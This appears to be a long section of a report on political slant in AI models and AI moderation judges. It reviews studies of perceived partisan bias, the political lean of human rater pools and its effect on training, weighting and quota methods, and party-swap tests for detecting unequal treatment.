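Answer B has a perfect average of zero, yet 70 of the 200 raters see a slant in it, and most of those 70 think it goes against their own party. This is a small example of the hostile media effect. An answer in which nobody saw a slant would also average zero, so a tester can't distinguish the two kinds of answer from the average alone.

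The average also depends on how many people from each party took part. With twice as many Democrats as Republicans in the sample, answer B would score +0.08 and appear to lean right, even though nobody's rating had changed. Testers should recruit both parties in equal numbers, or weight them equally, and publish each party's score separately. The share of people who see any slant is also worth publishing, because left and right ratings can cancel out within a party as well as between parties.

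### What Americans saw in 24 models

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had 10,007 Americans make 18 assessments each, for a total of 180,126. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in seven.

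Democrats said that the models favoured them, which is the most informative result here. If raters had only been seeing hostility to their own side, as the students in the Beirut study did, Democrats would have reported a slant to the right.

OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, and people in both parties ranked Elon Musk's xAI second. On average, the models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. But the parties disagreed about Google's models, in which Republicans did see a slant.

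Perceived slant varied widely between models. Fox Business reports an average score of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3. Raters saw a left slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with a perceived left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and none on 21. A score like o3's is possible even when most raters see no slant. On the scale in the example above, −0.17 could come from 30 per cent of raters seeing a left slant, 13 per cent a right slant and the rest none.

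Answers on whether to abolish the death penalty show what raters were reacting to. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because an execution leaves no second chance, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Raters placed its answer on the left. They scored Gemini's answer, which gave strong arguments for both sides, as neutral, and Amazon Nova's as fairly far to the right.

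By late summer 2025, the order had changed. Hall reports that in a new run on the major models then available, people saw Grok as furthest left, which its marketing would not have suggested, and Gemini as the only one without a noticeable left slant. In a breakdown by party covering five models, Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five.

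A larger set of ratings, from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives yet another result for Grok. In that study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 disputed issues without knowing which model had written them. The default answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick got more approval from the liberal side. Grok 4.1's answers did not, and the side that approved of them more varied by issue.

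Grok itself may have changed, but the question was also different. Stray and colleagues mainly report whether people approved of an answer, not whether they thought it slanted, and they grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party. Their study counts a Republican who wants abortion to stay legal with the other supporters of legal abortion, while a party score would average her rating with those of Republicans who want to ban it. Grouping by position is better for finding out whether an answer on abortion is fair to both sides, but a party score is still necessary for finding out whether one party might reject an overseer.

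The 2025 results also depend on how the researchers obtained the answers. The Washington Post's June 2026 test reused their questions, and *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) says that the Post also copied their standing instructions, apart from a shorter word limit. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, which replicated the Post's test, found that those instructions made GPT-5.5's answers markedly more one-sided even without the word limit. If the older models reacted the same way, the 10,007 raters read answers that were more one-sided than most users would have seen.

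Some of the wording was also loaded. One question asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Human raters can partly correct for such wording, because a Republican who values academic freedom need not rate an answer that favours it as slanted. The Post's method sorted arguments into left and right, so it could not make this correction.

### Asking a model to be neutral

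Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a simple remedy, an instruction telling the models to take a neutral stance, and had people rate the new answers. According to Harrison, these answers used more words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". People saw less bias in them, thought them better and trusted them more. The Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs, reports in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* that perceived slant fell most among Republicans. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

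Part of this improvement may come from a more cautious tone. A model can call an issue complex, recommend careful consideration and then argue for one side, and a hurried reader may remember the caution more than the argument. So a developer who uses such an instruction should repeat the tests on the text to check that the arguments have become more balanced, not just the wording.

In the late-summer data, Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones, even though each party rated answers that leaned its own way higher than the other party did. This suggests that a company could please both parties with neutral answers.

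However, it is hard to know which rating came first in people's minds, because a reader who likes an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted. Stray and colleagues asked people about approval, bias, fairness, trust and three similar things, and the ratings were so closely correlated that they appeared to measure a single attitude.

Their experiment avoids the problem because the researchers, not the readers, decided which answers were one-sided. They had GPT 5.4 write an answer for each side of an issue and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. Approval of the balanced answers differed between people on the two sides by less than 5 per cent on average, and was less than 10 per cent below the approval people gave to an answer that took their side. So people liked agreement slightly better than balance, which is less flattering than Hall's result, but a developer would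 lose little approval by choosing balance.

Neutrality has other drawbacks that a slant score doesn't measure. In February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed the fault. A refusal to answer has no slant either, as Stray and colleagues point out, but it doesn't help the person who asked. Hall also told Harrison that a neutral stance can favour the status quo, and he advised companies to decide which of their values are not negotiable.

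### Facts that people dislike

An obvious objection is that people may call a true statement biased because they dislike it. Suppose an AI model tells the woman in the identification case, correctly, that the 90,000 voters without a driving licence have not all lost the vote. She may well rate this as slanted to the right. A developer who used her rating to train the model would then be training it to leave out facts.

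Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't believe that this explains their results. They say that most of their topics are trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and that Democrats and independents, as well as Republicans, saw slant on many of them. The second point is stronger, because annoyance might lead a Republican to call an accurate answer left-wing but wouldn't explain why a Democrat who enjoyed reading it did the same.

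But a Democrat could also call an answer left-wing because it sounds like her own party, and still think it correct. Several of the topics, such as tariffs, have a large factual component. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* cites 2024 work by Fulay and colleagues in which reward models trained only to be truthful still tended to lean modestly left. Some of the slant people perceived may therefore have been accuracy, though this can hardly explain the death penalty answers.

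Hall acknowledged to Harrison that people can see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as partisan. He said the team planned to test questions with clear factual answers, though he thought even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as biased.

This limits how far the 2025 study's findings apply to AI judges. Its raters assessed chatbots' answers to policy questions, whereas an AI judge that labels election posts mainly decides questions of fact. A platform can still ask people in both parties how slanted its judge's labels seem, but it should reject any change that makes the labels more popular and less accurate.

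### Rewriting news for the other party

Surveys of 10,000 people are too expensive to repeat for every new model. Hall suggested to Harrison that companies might one day survey small groups and train AI models to predict everyone else's reactions, though he said models couldn't yet do this accurately. Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested that ability in *Can AI Debias the News?*, a study of whether AI can make news from one side acceptable to the other.

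The study used ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC. A pilot group of conservatives had trusted these ten least out of twenty. In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones without changing the argument. For example, in "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". Then 176 Republicans read all ten items, each randomly shown in its original or softened form, and rated them on seven-point scales.

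The softened wording made no detectable difference to how biased, trustworthy or complete Republicans found the headlines, or to how open they were to the views in them. But when 100 other conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the softened ones slightly less biased, at 59 instead of 63 on a scale of 0 to 100. Raters who compare two texts can notice differences they would miss in ordinary reading, so a gap between two models in a paired survey may be larger than the gap their users experience.

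The second experiment, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, edited the same headlines more heavily. The researchers told o3-mini to rephrase them in a calmer way that suited "a conservative communication style", and this time allowed it to restructure sentences. In the civil rights headline, o3-mini changed the statement that Trump's order permitted discrimination to say that the order was "viewed as permitting discrimination".

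The changes helped modestly. Conservatives' trust in the headlines rose by 0.37 points on the seven-point scale, and the bias they saw against conservatives fell by 0.34 points. They also found the headlines slightly more complete. Liberals' trust rose too, by 0.16 points. Across both parties, openness to the article's view rose by 0.19 points. The effects on trust, openness and perceived bias were strongest among people who already distrusted the media.

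"Debiasing" may not be the right word for this, since the instruction asked for a conservative style, not a neutral one. The phrase "viewed as permitting discrimination" also makes a weaker claim than the original. When other conservatives compared the two versions, they said in 38 per cent of cases that a factual claim had changed, compared with 24 per cent for the simple word swaps. Some of the added trust may have come from giving readers less information.

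Feroz and Kunst tested whether AI could have predicted these results by having six OpenAI models simulate the participants. Each simulated person had a real participant's age, gender, race and attitudes, and rated the same headlines. In the first experiment, all six models predicted clear improvements on every measure, but real Republicans had shown none. In the second, all six got the direction right but overestimated the fall in perceived bias. It fell by 0.16 points among real participants of both parties, while the models predicted falls of 0.30 to 0.58 points.

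The models also wrongly predicted who would react. Three of them predicted a backlash from liberals that did not occur. All six predicted that the strongest partisans would respond most in trust and openness, but among real people the strength of party identity made no difference. Newer models did no better, at least within this group. GPT-5, the most advanced of the six, overestimated the most on three of the four measures in the second experiment. A platform that rewords its "checked by AI" notice and asks a model whether Republicans will now find it fair is likely to get an overly optimistic answer, so it should show the notice to some Republicans first.

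## Choosing human raters and checking their politics

An AI judge learns what counts as "misleading" or "harmful" from human raters, so a company that waits until the judge is finished to check for political slant is checking late. It could check before the raters label any posts whether they lean to one side and whether that lean would change their labels.

### Who the raters are

Paid raters of AI answers are often crowd workers or contractors (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). The datasets that outsiders can study usually contain the request, the competing answers and the rater's choice, and sometimes a number identifying the rater, so outsiders can't tell from them how the raters vote.

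OpenAI described the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in a 2022 paper. They were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. OpenAI didn't report their politics. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated for its commercial systems.

University researchers publish more, and their rater pools lean left even when they try to prevent it. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) used a screening survey to recruit two politically diverse groups of Americans. One group was 59 per cent liberal and 29 per cent conservative, and the other was 54 per cent liberal and 30 per cent conservative. In national polls, self-described conservatives have outnumbered self-described liberals for decades. *Operationalizing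 Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) aimed for political balance among 1,095 American and German raters but still recruited too few conservatives.

Raters in a Dutch study also leaned left. For *DpgMedia2019*, Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019) asked newspaper subscribers to judge whether articles were partisan. Of these raters, 48 per cent placed themselves on the left, 33 per cent in the middle and 19 per cent on the right.

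Part of the reason may be who signs up for such work. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that crowdsourcing firms have trouble reaching older people, widowed people and regular churchgoers. In the United States, older people and churchgoers are more Republican than average.

### How much politics changes a label

A lopsided pool matters only if left-leaning and right-leaning raters label the same post differently. Sap and colleagues found that they do, and that the direction of the difference depends on the post. In their larger study, 641 people rated 15 short posts. More conservative raters found posts that expressed prejudice against Black people less racist (correlation −0.44) and posts that merely contained swearwords more offensive (0.17). A platform with mostly liberal raters would therefore be stricter about such prejudice and more relaxed about swearing than one with mostly conservative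 raters.

Specific beliefs predicted the ratings better than political leaning did, so a company that knows only its raters' politics can predict their labels only roughly. Ratings of the prejudiced posts had a correlation of −0.57 with a scale of racist beliefs and 0.53 with belief in the harm of hate speech. In the smaller study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, political leaning had no significant effect on ratings of the prejudiced posts, though conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

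Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, had a Democrat, a Republican and an independent rate each of 3,750 comments on cable-news videos about LGBTQ issues as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ people, or as irrelevant. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 between Democrats and independents, 0.41 between Democrats and Republicans, and 0.40 between Republicans and independents.

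One comment thanked somebody for a story that showed "how messed up the treatment is for Trans people". The Democrat and the independent called the comment positive, and the Republican called it negative. "Treatment" can mean how others behave towards trans people or the medical care they get, and each rater may have picked the meaning that seemed more natural to them.

These gaps are real but modest, and because each comment had only one rater from each party, nobody can tell how often two Republicans would have disagreed. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) compared agreement within and across parties, using 2,338 cable-news comments that people had rated for offensiveness. On a similar scale, Democrats scored 0.18 for agreement among themselves and 0.15 for agreement with everyone else. Republicans scored 0.14 and 0.15.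 A joke that the "Dems" would soon count abortions as covid deaths offended 78 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats. Most of the disagreement about offensiveness was evidently between individuals, regardless of party.

Yeh and colleagues found no significant difference between Dutch raters of different political leanings. But the raters agreed little with one another (the agreement score was 0.18 after the researchers removed unreliable answers), which could hide a political effect. Only about one in 700 raters called themselves extreme right.

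### How a pool can reverse a verdict

A modest difference between the parties is enough to change a verdict when the vote is close. Suppose 60 per cent of left-leaning raters and 40 per cent of right-leaning raters call a post harmful. If a share $p$ of the pool leans left, the share of the whole pool that calls it harmful is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

The table adds the chance that a majority of randomly drawn raters will find the post harmful.

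| Pool | Share calling the post harmful | Chance of a "harmful" verdict from 3 raters | From 301 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% left-leaning | 56% | 59% | 98% |
| Evenly split | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% left-leaning | 44% | 41% | 2% |

Under a majority rule, the two lopsided pools give opposite verdicts on the same post, although no individual rater has changed her mind. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because a panel of three often departs from its pool's lean by chance, while a panel of 301 reproduces it almost every time.

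### Whether it is false, and whether to remove it

The word "harmful" in that example covers several questions. A rater may want a false post to stay up because she thinks it is true, because she thinks platforms shouldn't remove false posts, or because it helps her party. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) designed an experiment to distinguish these three reasons, which they call the fact gap, the preference gap and party promotion.

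In summer 2021, 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans each saw two headlines from a set of 18 false ones. One headline favored the respondent's party, usually by attacking a politician from the other party, and the second favored the other party. One pro-Republican headline claimed that President Biden broke his own mask mandate hours after signing it. To reduce partisan disagreement about the facts, the researchers told everyone that independent fact-checkers had found the headline false. They then asked whether the company should remove it, whether removal would be censorship and whether the respondent would report it as harmful.

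They separated the other two explanations with a simple model of each answer:

$$Y = \gamma_D D + \gamma_R R + \beta_D (D \times H_D) + \beta_R (R \times H_R) + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is 1 if the respondent wants the headline removed and 0 otherwise. $D$ and $R$ mark Democratic and Republican respondents, $H_D$ and $H_R$ mark headlines that favour each party, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term. Each $\gamma$ is a party's removal rate for headlines that favour its opponents, and each $\beta$ is the change in that rate when a headline favours that party instead. The preference gap is $\gamma_D - \gamma_R$, and a negative $\beta$ is party promotion.

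Democrats wanted to remove 75 per cent of the headlines that favoured Republicans, and Republicans wanted to remove 34 per cent of those that favoured Democrats, a preference gap of 41 points. When headlines favoured their own side, Democrats wanted to remove 64 per cent, 11 points fewer, while Republicans still wanted to remove 34 per cent. That share could have been lower, so Republicans' low starting point doesn't explain why they showed no favouritism.

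Responses to the other two questions were similar. Overall, 49 per cent of Democrats and 27 per cent of Republicans would have reported a headline as harmful, and Democrats were 13 percentage points less likely to report one that favoured their party. Whichever party the headline favoured, 65 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats saw removing it as censorship.

The warning from fact-checkers didn't completely close the fact gap. Respondents still rated a fifth of the headlines as accurate. Democrats believed 25 per cent of the headlines that favoured their own party and 11 per cent of those that favoured Republicans. Republicans believed 32 per cent of the headlines that favoured their own party and 21 per cent of those that favoured Democrats.

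Appel and colleagues checked their result in three ways. Among people who agreed that a headline was inaccurate, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The gap also remained for eight headlines that both parties found about equally unbelievable. In a statistical breakdown, belief in a headline's accuracy explained very little of the preference gap, but about 62 per cent of Democrats' leniency on removal and 32 per cent of their leniency on reporting. This breakdown is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people's beliefs.

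Answering a survey is also easier than flagging a post on a platform, where flagging has consequences. The experiment left out independents and tested only political headlines, most of them hostile. Its results may not last. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech, so the preference gap may follow what party leaders are saying. They also mention that misinformation favourable to Republicans is more common on real platforms, so Republicans may have learned to expect that removals will mostly affect them.

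Their figures show why a company should ask its raters about falsehood and removal separately. Balancing the pool by party makes factual verdicts fairer. In an evenly split pool, 23 per cent of raters would believe a false pro-Democratic headline and about 22 per cent a false pro-Republican one, because the two parties' biases nearly cancel out. In a pool that is 80 per cent Democratic, the figures are 24 and 15 per cent.

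Balancing the pool of raters can't cancel out partisan differences over removal, because there is no neutral answer for the two sides to average towards. In a pool with 80 per cent Democrats, a majority would remove both the pro-Democratic headlines (58 per cent) and the others (67 per cent). With 20 per cent Democrats, a majority would leave both kinds up. Whoever recruits the pool is therefore choosing the removal policy, perhaps without knowing it. A platform would do better to set that policy openly and have raters decide only whether a post is false. Appel and colleagues suggest studying whether the parties could agree on milder measures, such as a warning label.

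### What models learn from partisan raters

Models trained on raters' labels pick up some of these differences. Pofcher and colleagues trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3 on each party's labels and had each classify 150,000 new comments. The Democratic and independent copies agreed with each other (0.67) more than either did with the Republican copy (0.57), the same pattern as among the human raters. Models without this training were also slightly closer to Democrats. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 2024, matched 60 per cent of the Democrats' labels and 55 per cent of the Republicans'.

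Ali and colleagues asked raters to score replies to questions about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Conservatives rated the same replies about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, but political leaning made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. The researchers then trained seven models to write answers using liberals' ratings of emotional awareness, and the same seven using conservatives' ratings. The raters' politics had a small effect on the models' answers. An AI judge scored the models trained on liberals' ratings about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness, with no significant difference in toxicity.

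A much larger effect appeared when the topic was politics. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, started with two identical copies of each of three models. They trained one copy on feedback from a pool of 90 per cent Democrats and the other on feedback from a pool of 90 per cent Republicans, then asked both 160 survey questions that divide the parties and weren't used in the training. The two copies of the smallest model answered 41 per cent of the questions differently, compared with 12 per cent for the middle model and 21 per cent for the largest. In all 15 runs, the Democratic-trained copy gave more Democratic answers on average. The smallest model's copies differed almost as often on subjects that the researchers had left out of the training entirely, such as foreign policy.

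These raters were simulated and always preferred the answer most popular with their party in the survey data, whereas the real partisans in the other studies often disagreed with their own side. Törnberg and colleagues also deliberately used strong training. With gentler training, the copies differed on fewer than 4 per cent of questions for two models. The results therefore show what a lopsided pool of raters can do, but don't establish its usual effect.

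The experiment also applies to companies that train models on their users' feedback, because those users act as raters whom nobody selected. Törnberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, even when they earned money for accurate answers. If each model learned from its own users, the two would become more different politically.

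Santurkar and colleagues found a similar shift in 2023, in models that are now obsolete. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 1,498 survey questions, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci matched very conservative and very liberal people almost equally, at 0.77. Its preference-trained successor, text-davinci-003, scored 0.66 with very conservative people and 0.71 with very liberal ones. The preference-trained OpenAI models were also closer to well-off and well-educated people, and matched old, widowed and very religious people poorly.

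Text-davinci-003 also usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer. When asked about Joe Biden, that answer was approval, although real Democrats vary in their views of him. Preference training can exaggerate a majority's view in this way.

The groups that these models matched best resemble the InstructGPT workforce. Santurkar and colleagues didn't know who had rated for the commercial models, so they did not attribute the match to the raters. AI21's preference-trained model showed no shift toward those groups, and the answers of OpenAI's models on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

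Later work has confirmed the lean but has not settled its cause. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares 60,000 real voters surveyed in 2022 with models told to answer as an American voter, and every model fell on the Democratic side. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that how well a reward model matched people's opinions depended more on the model than on the group it was compared with. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across reward models, so a developer who switches to another will probably still serve the same groups worst.

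### Ways to choose and count raters

**Screening** means admitting only some people to the pool. It is cheap and can bring in raters who understand a dialect or a subject. It can also be openly partisan. Sap and colleagues report that the makers of some hate-speech datasets chose crowd workers for their liberal views, presumably because they thought liberals would recognise hate speech better. Whatever the merits of that choice, a platform that trained its judge on such labels could not rebut a Republican's charge of bias.

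Hiring only independents may not make the pool politically neutral. In the study of LGBTQ comments, independents labelled much more like Democrats than like Republicans, although in the offensiveness ratings that Pandita and colleagues studied, independents agreed most with one another and with everyone else. Screening for quality could also skew the pool. A common method scores raters by how often they agree with the rest, so in a mostly liberal pool it could remove careful conservatives because they are outnumbered.

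**Quotas** fix the number of raters from each side in advance. They don't have to cost much on a small project. Pofcher and colleagues paid ten cents a label, or about $1,100 for their party-balanced dataset before fees. Someone must decide whether to recruit equal numbers from each party or match the electorate, and in a strongly Republican state the two could produce different verdicts. Raters also have to reveal their politics, and some may lie to get the work.

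A cheaper option is to have raters from one party predict how the other would label a post. Pandita and colleagues found that independents predicted each party's labels better than members of the opposing party did. But agreement between the independents' predictions and the labels most Republicans gave was only 0.35, so a company still needs Republican raters to find out what Republicans think.

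**Weighting** keeps whatever pool the company has and counts some raters more than others. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which a rater from group $s$ gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ its share of the pool. If a pool is 80 per cent left-leaning and the target is an even split, each left-leaning rater counts 0.625 times and each right-leaning rater 2.5 times. In the earlier example, this brings the share calling the post harmful from 56 per cent back to 50. The PAIR method gets the same effect by copying the labels of under-represented raters, so that ordinary training software can use them.

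Weighting makes the result less precise because it then depends heavily on a few raters. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 100 raters weighted this way give only as much precision as 64 weighted equally. Weighting also assumes that the conservatives in the pool resemble those outside it, and it can't correct for a group with no members in the pool. When the effective sample is too small, *proxymate* (2026) recommends collecting more labels from the missing groups, claiming less about the wider population or reporting a range.

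Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared quotas and weighting. In the quota method, they drew a panel by lottery to meet demographic quotas and trained only on its preferences. In the weighting method, they kept every rater and weighted each by the chance of being drawn. They proved that the weighted training objective equals the quota panel's objective averaged over many lotteries. They judged the trained models against 75 principles from a representative American panel, and concluded that it is better to make the raters representative from the start than to correct for unrepresentative raters afterwards. However, they used an existing dataset for both methods, so they did not test what happens when a company recruits raters from the groups it lacks.

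Törnberg and colleagues provide more direct evidence that mixing raters works. When they gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole population, the share of questions on which the copies differed fell from 32 per cent to 4 per cent, though they ran this test only once, on one small model. They also tried a balanced mix in which every example named the user's party, and one model learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions. Developers should therefore record raters' politics to check the pool but keep that information out of the training examples.

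**Separate reporting** means publishing each group's verdict next to the total, for example "60 per cent of left-leaning raters and 40 per cent of right-leaning raters". It doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right mix of raters, and readers can see when a majority exists only because one side had more raters. A majority vote discards this information, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) warns that the views lost are always those of the minority.

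Keeping raters' disagreement in the data can also produce a better model. In one experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models to be less toxic. Toxicity fell by 0.24 when they used every rating, by 0.16 when they used the majority vote, and by 0.04 when they used only replies on which all raters agreed. One average score per reply worked nearly as well as every rating (0.23), so the advantage of keeping every rating didn't come only from having more data.

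Group figures are noisy when each post has only a few raters, and publishing them may encourage people to see every label as a partisan dispute. The platform also still needs a rule for posts that split the groups 60 to 40, such as using a politically balanced jury or requiring both sides to agree.

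## Testing an AI judge for unequal treatment of the parties

An AI judge can favor one side even if its pool of raters was balanced. The developer also picks the model to train, writes its instructions and decides how much information it gets about a post's author. Each of these choices can add a slant, so someone has to test the finished judge. Critics will probably start by counting how many posts it flags from each side.

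### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

Suppose that party A's supporters write 1,000 posts about an election and party B's supporters write another 1,000, and that 10 per cent of A's posts and 20 per cent of B's are false. For both parties, the judge catches 80 per cent of false posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 100 | 200 |
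| False posts flagged | 80 | 160 |
| True posts wrongly flagged | 45 | 40 |
| All flags | 125 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are mistakes | 36% | 20% |

The judge treats the parties equally, because it flags false posts at the same rate for both sides, and true posts at the same rate for both sides. The outcomes are still unequal. Party B's supporters could complain that they get 60 per cent more flags, and Party A's that more than a third of the flags on their posts are mistakes. Neither complaint is evidence of favouritism. The judge could make the totals match only by favouring B. To bring B's flags down to 125 with the same number of false alarms, it would have to catch only 85 of B's 200 false posts (43 per cent) while still catching 80 per cent of A's.

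This problem arose with Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 presidential election. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the Trump group and 4.5 per cent of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, so a politically neutral rule could have produced a similar gap. The researchers didn't know why Twitter had suspended any particular account. Their result doesn't rule out bias, but it does mean that the gap alone isn't enough to prove it.

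One objection is that someone must first decide what is false. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* argues that "misinformation" is vague and contested enough to serve as a cover for bias. Mosleh and colleagues anticipated this, so they had 970 Republicans and Democrats, as well as eight professional fact-checkers, rate how trustworthy the news sites were. When they repeated the analysis with the Republicans' ratings alone, the Trump group still shared more from distrusted sites. The politically balanced raters had placed the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* among the more trustworthy sites, so they weren't just marking down conservative outlets. The researchers also simulated a policy of suspending people for sharing links to sites that the balanced raters distrusted, and it still suspended more Republicans,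 as quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*.

But rating whole sites is crude, because a distrusted site can publish a true story. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead. They used Community Notes, in which X users write corrections to posts and a bridging rule decides which ones X publishes. Of the 19,569 notes that passed between January 2023 and June 2024, 70 per cent were on posts by Republicans, although Democrats posted more on X. Users still choose which posts to write notes about, and agreement across parties doesn't prove that a note is true, but Republicans can't attribute these results to liberal fact-checkers.

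Mosleh and colleagues warn that the users they studied don't represent Republicans and Democrats in general, and that the pattern may differ at other times. Their argument would be the same if Democrats shared more falsehoods and were suspended more often.

Treatment can also be unequal without being partisan. After Twitter put a warning on a post in which Trump accused his opponents of stealing the 2020 election, supporters reposted his words verbatim. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* reports that Twitter labelled some of these copies and missed others posted mostly in the same ten minutes. All of the copies favoured the same politician, so the labelling was inconsistent rather than partisan, and a test for partisan treatment has to distinguish the two.

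### How to run a party-swap test

The cleanest test keeps the text of a post the same and changes only its author's party. Many AI judges are told who is speaking. The fact-checking instructions in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), for example, include the source of each claim. This information can change a verdict substantially. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements. The models agreed closely with one another when they didn't know the source, but this agreement broke down when the researchers named one. All four models, especially the Chinese model DeepSeek, agreed less with a statement when the researchers attributed it to a Chinese person.

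Changing the author isn't enough when the judge sees only the text, or when only one side makes the claim. The tester then has to write a matching claim for the other side, like the Republican's post about the old identification law. It is hard to make the two claims equally loose, so it would be sensible to have people from both parties confirm that the pairs match before anyone sees the judge's verdicts.

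Next, the tester runs every version several times and counts the pairs in which the verdict changes. Some verdicts will change for no political reason, so the test also needs control pairs. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) included such controls in a study of seven models and 5,600 pairs of prompts about international conflicts. The study swapped countries instead of parties, but the design would work for either. Some pairs involved rivals such as Russia and Ukraine, while the controls involved invented countries or ones with no recent quarrel. Rewording a prompt's opening sentence was enough to make the two answers differ considerably. Swapping the countries added a further 1.24 points of unevenness for the rivals, on a scale of 0 to 15, and 0.57 points for the controls, and only the excess over the controls suggests political bias.

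In a hypothetical test, an AI judge sees 1,000 posts twice, once with a Democratic author and once with a Republican one. It flags only the Republican version of 60 posts and only the Democratic version of 20. When the tester changes the author's star sign instead, 30 verdicts change, 15 in each direction. The party label changes 50 more verdicts than the star sign does, and the judge flags 40 more posts, or four percentage points more, when the author is Republican. Reporting only this net difference would hide bias if the judge were unfair to Republicans on some topics and to Democrats on others.

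When a judge is very consistent, even a handful of changed verdicts is statistically significant. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) therefore sets a margin, mainly five changed verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Across its twelve general bias tests, the median language-model judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, slightly more than the 8.7 changed by GPT-4o, from 2024. A board should choose its margin before the test, because otherwise each party will prefer the margin that suits it.

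The tester also needs to use the judge's real instructions, which often include a few worked examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that, in tests with questions about videos, examples that mostly ended in "accept" raised a judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. An equal skew towards "reject" made no such difference. If a developer illustrated "acceptable" with one party's posts and "misleading" with the other's, the judge might pick up a partisan pattern that did not come from its training. The tester therefore has reason to repeat the test whenever the instructions change.

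### What party labels and political roles do

The most direct test of party labels, though now old, is *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024). It gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, showing each statement five times, once without a party and once with each of four party labels. The models classified each statement as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. The Green label made a "positive" rating 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the label of the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" rating 17.2 points more likely.

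People had shown the same tendency in an earlier experiment with these statements, but only for the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models also reacted to the two centrist parties, and they reacted more strongly overall than people did. Under the same statistical method, the Green label raised the likelihood of "positive" by 46 points for the models and 22 points for people.

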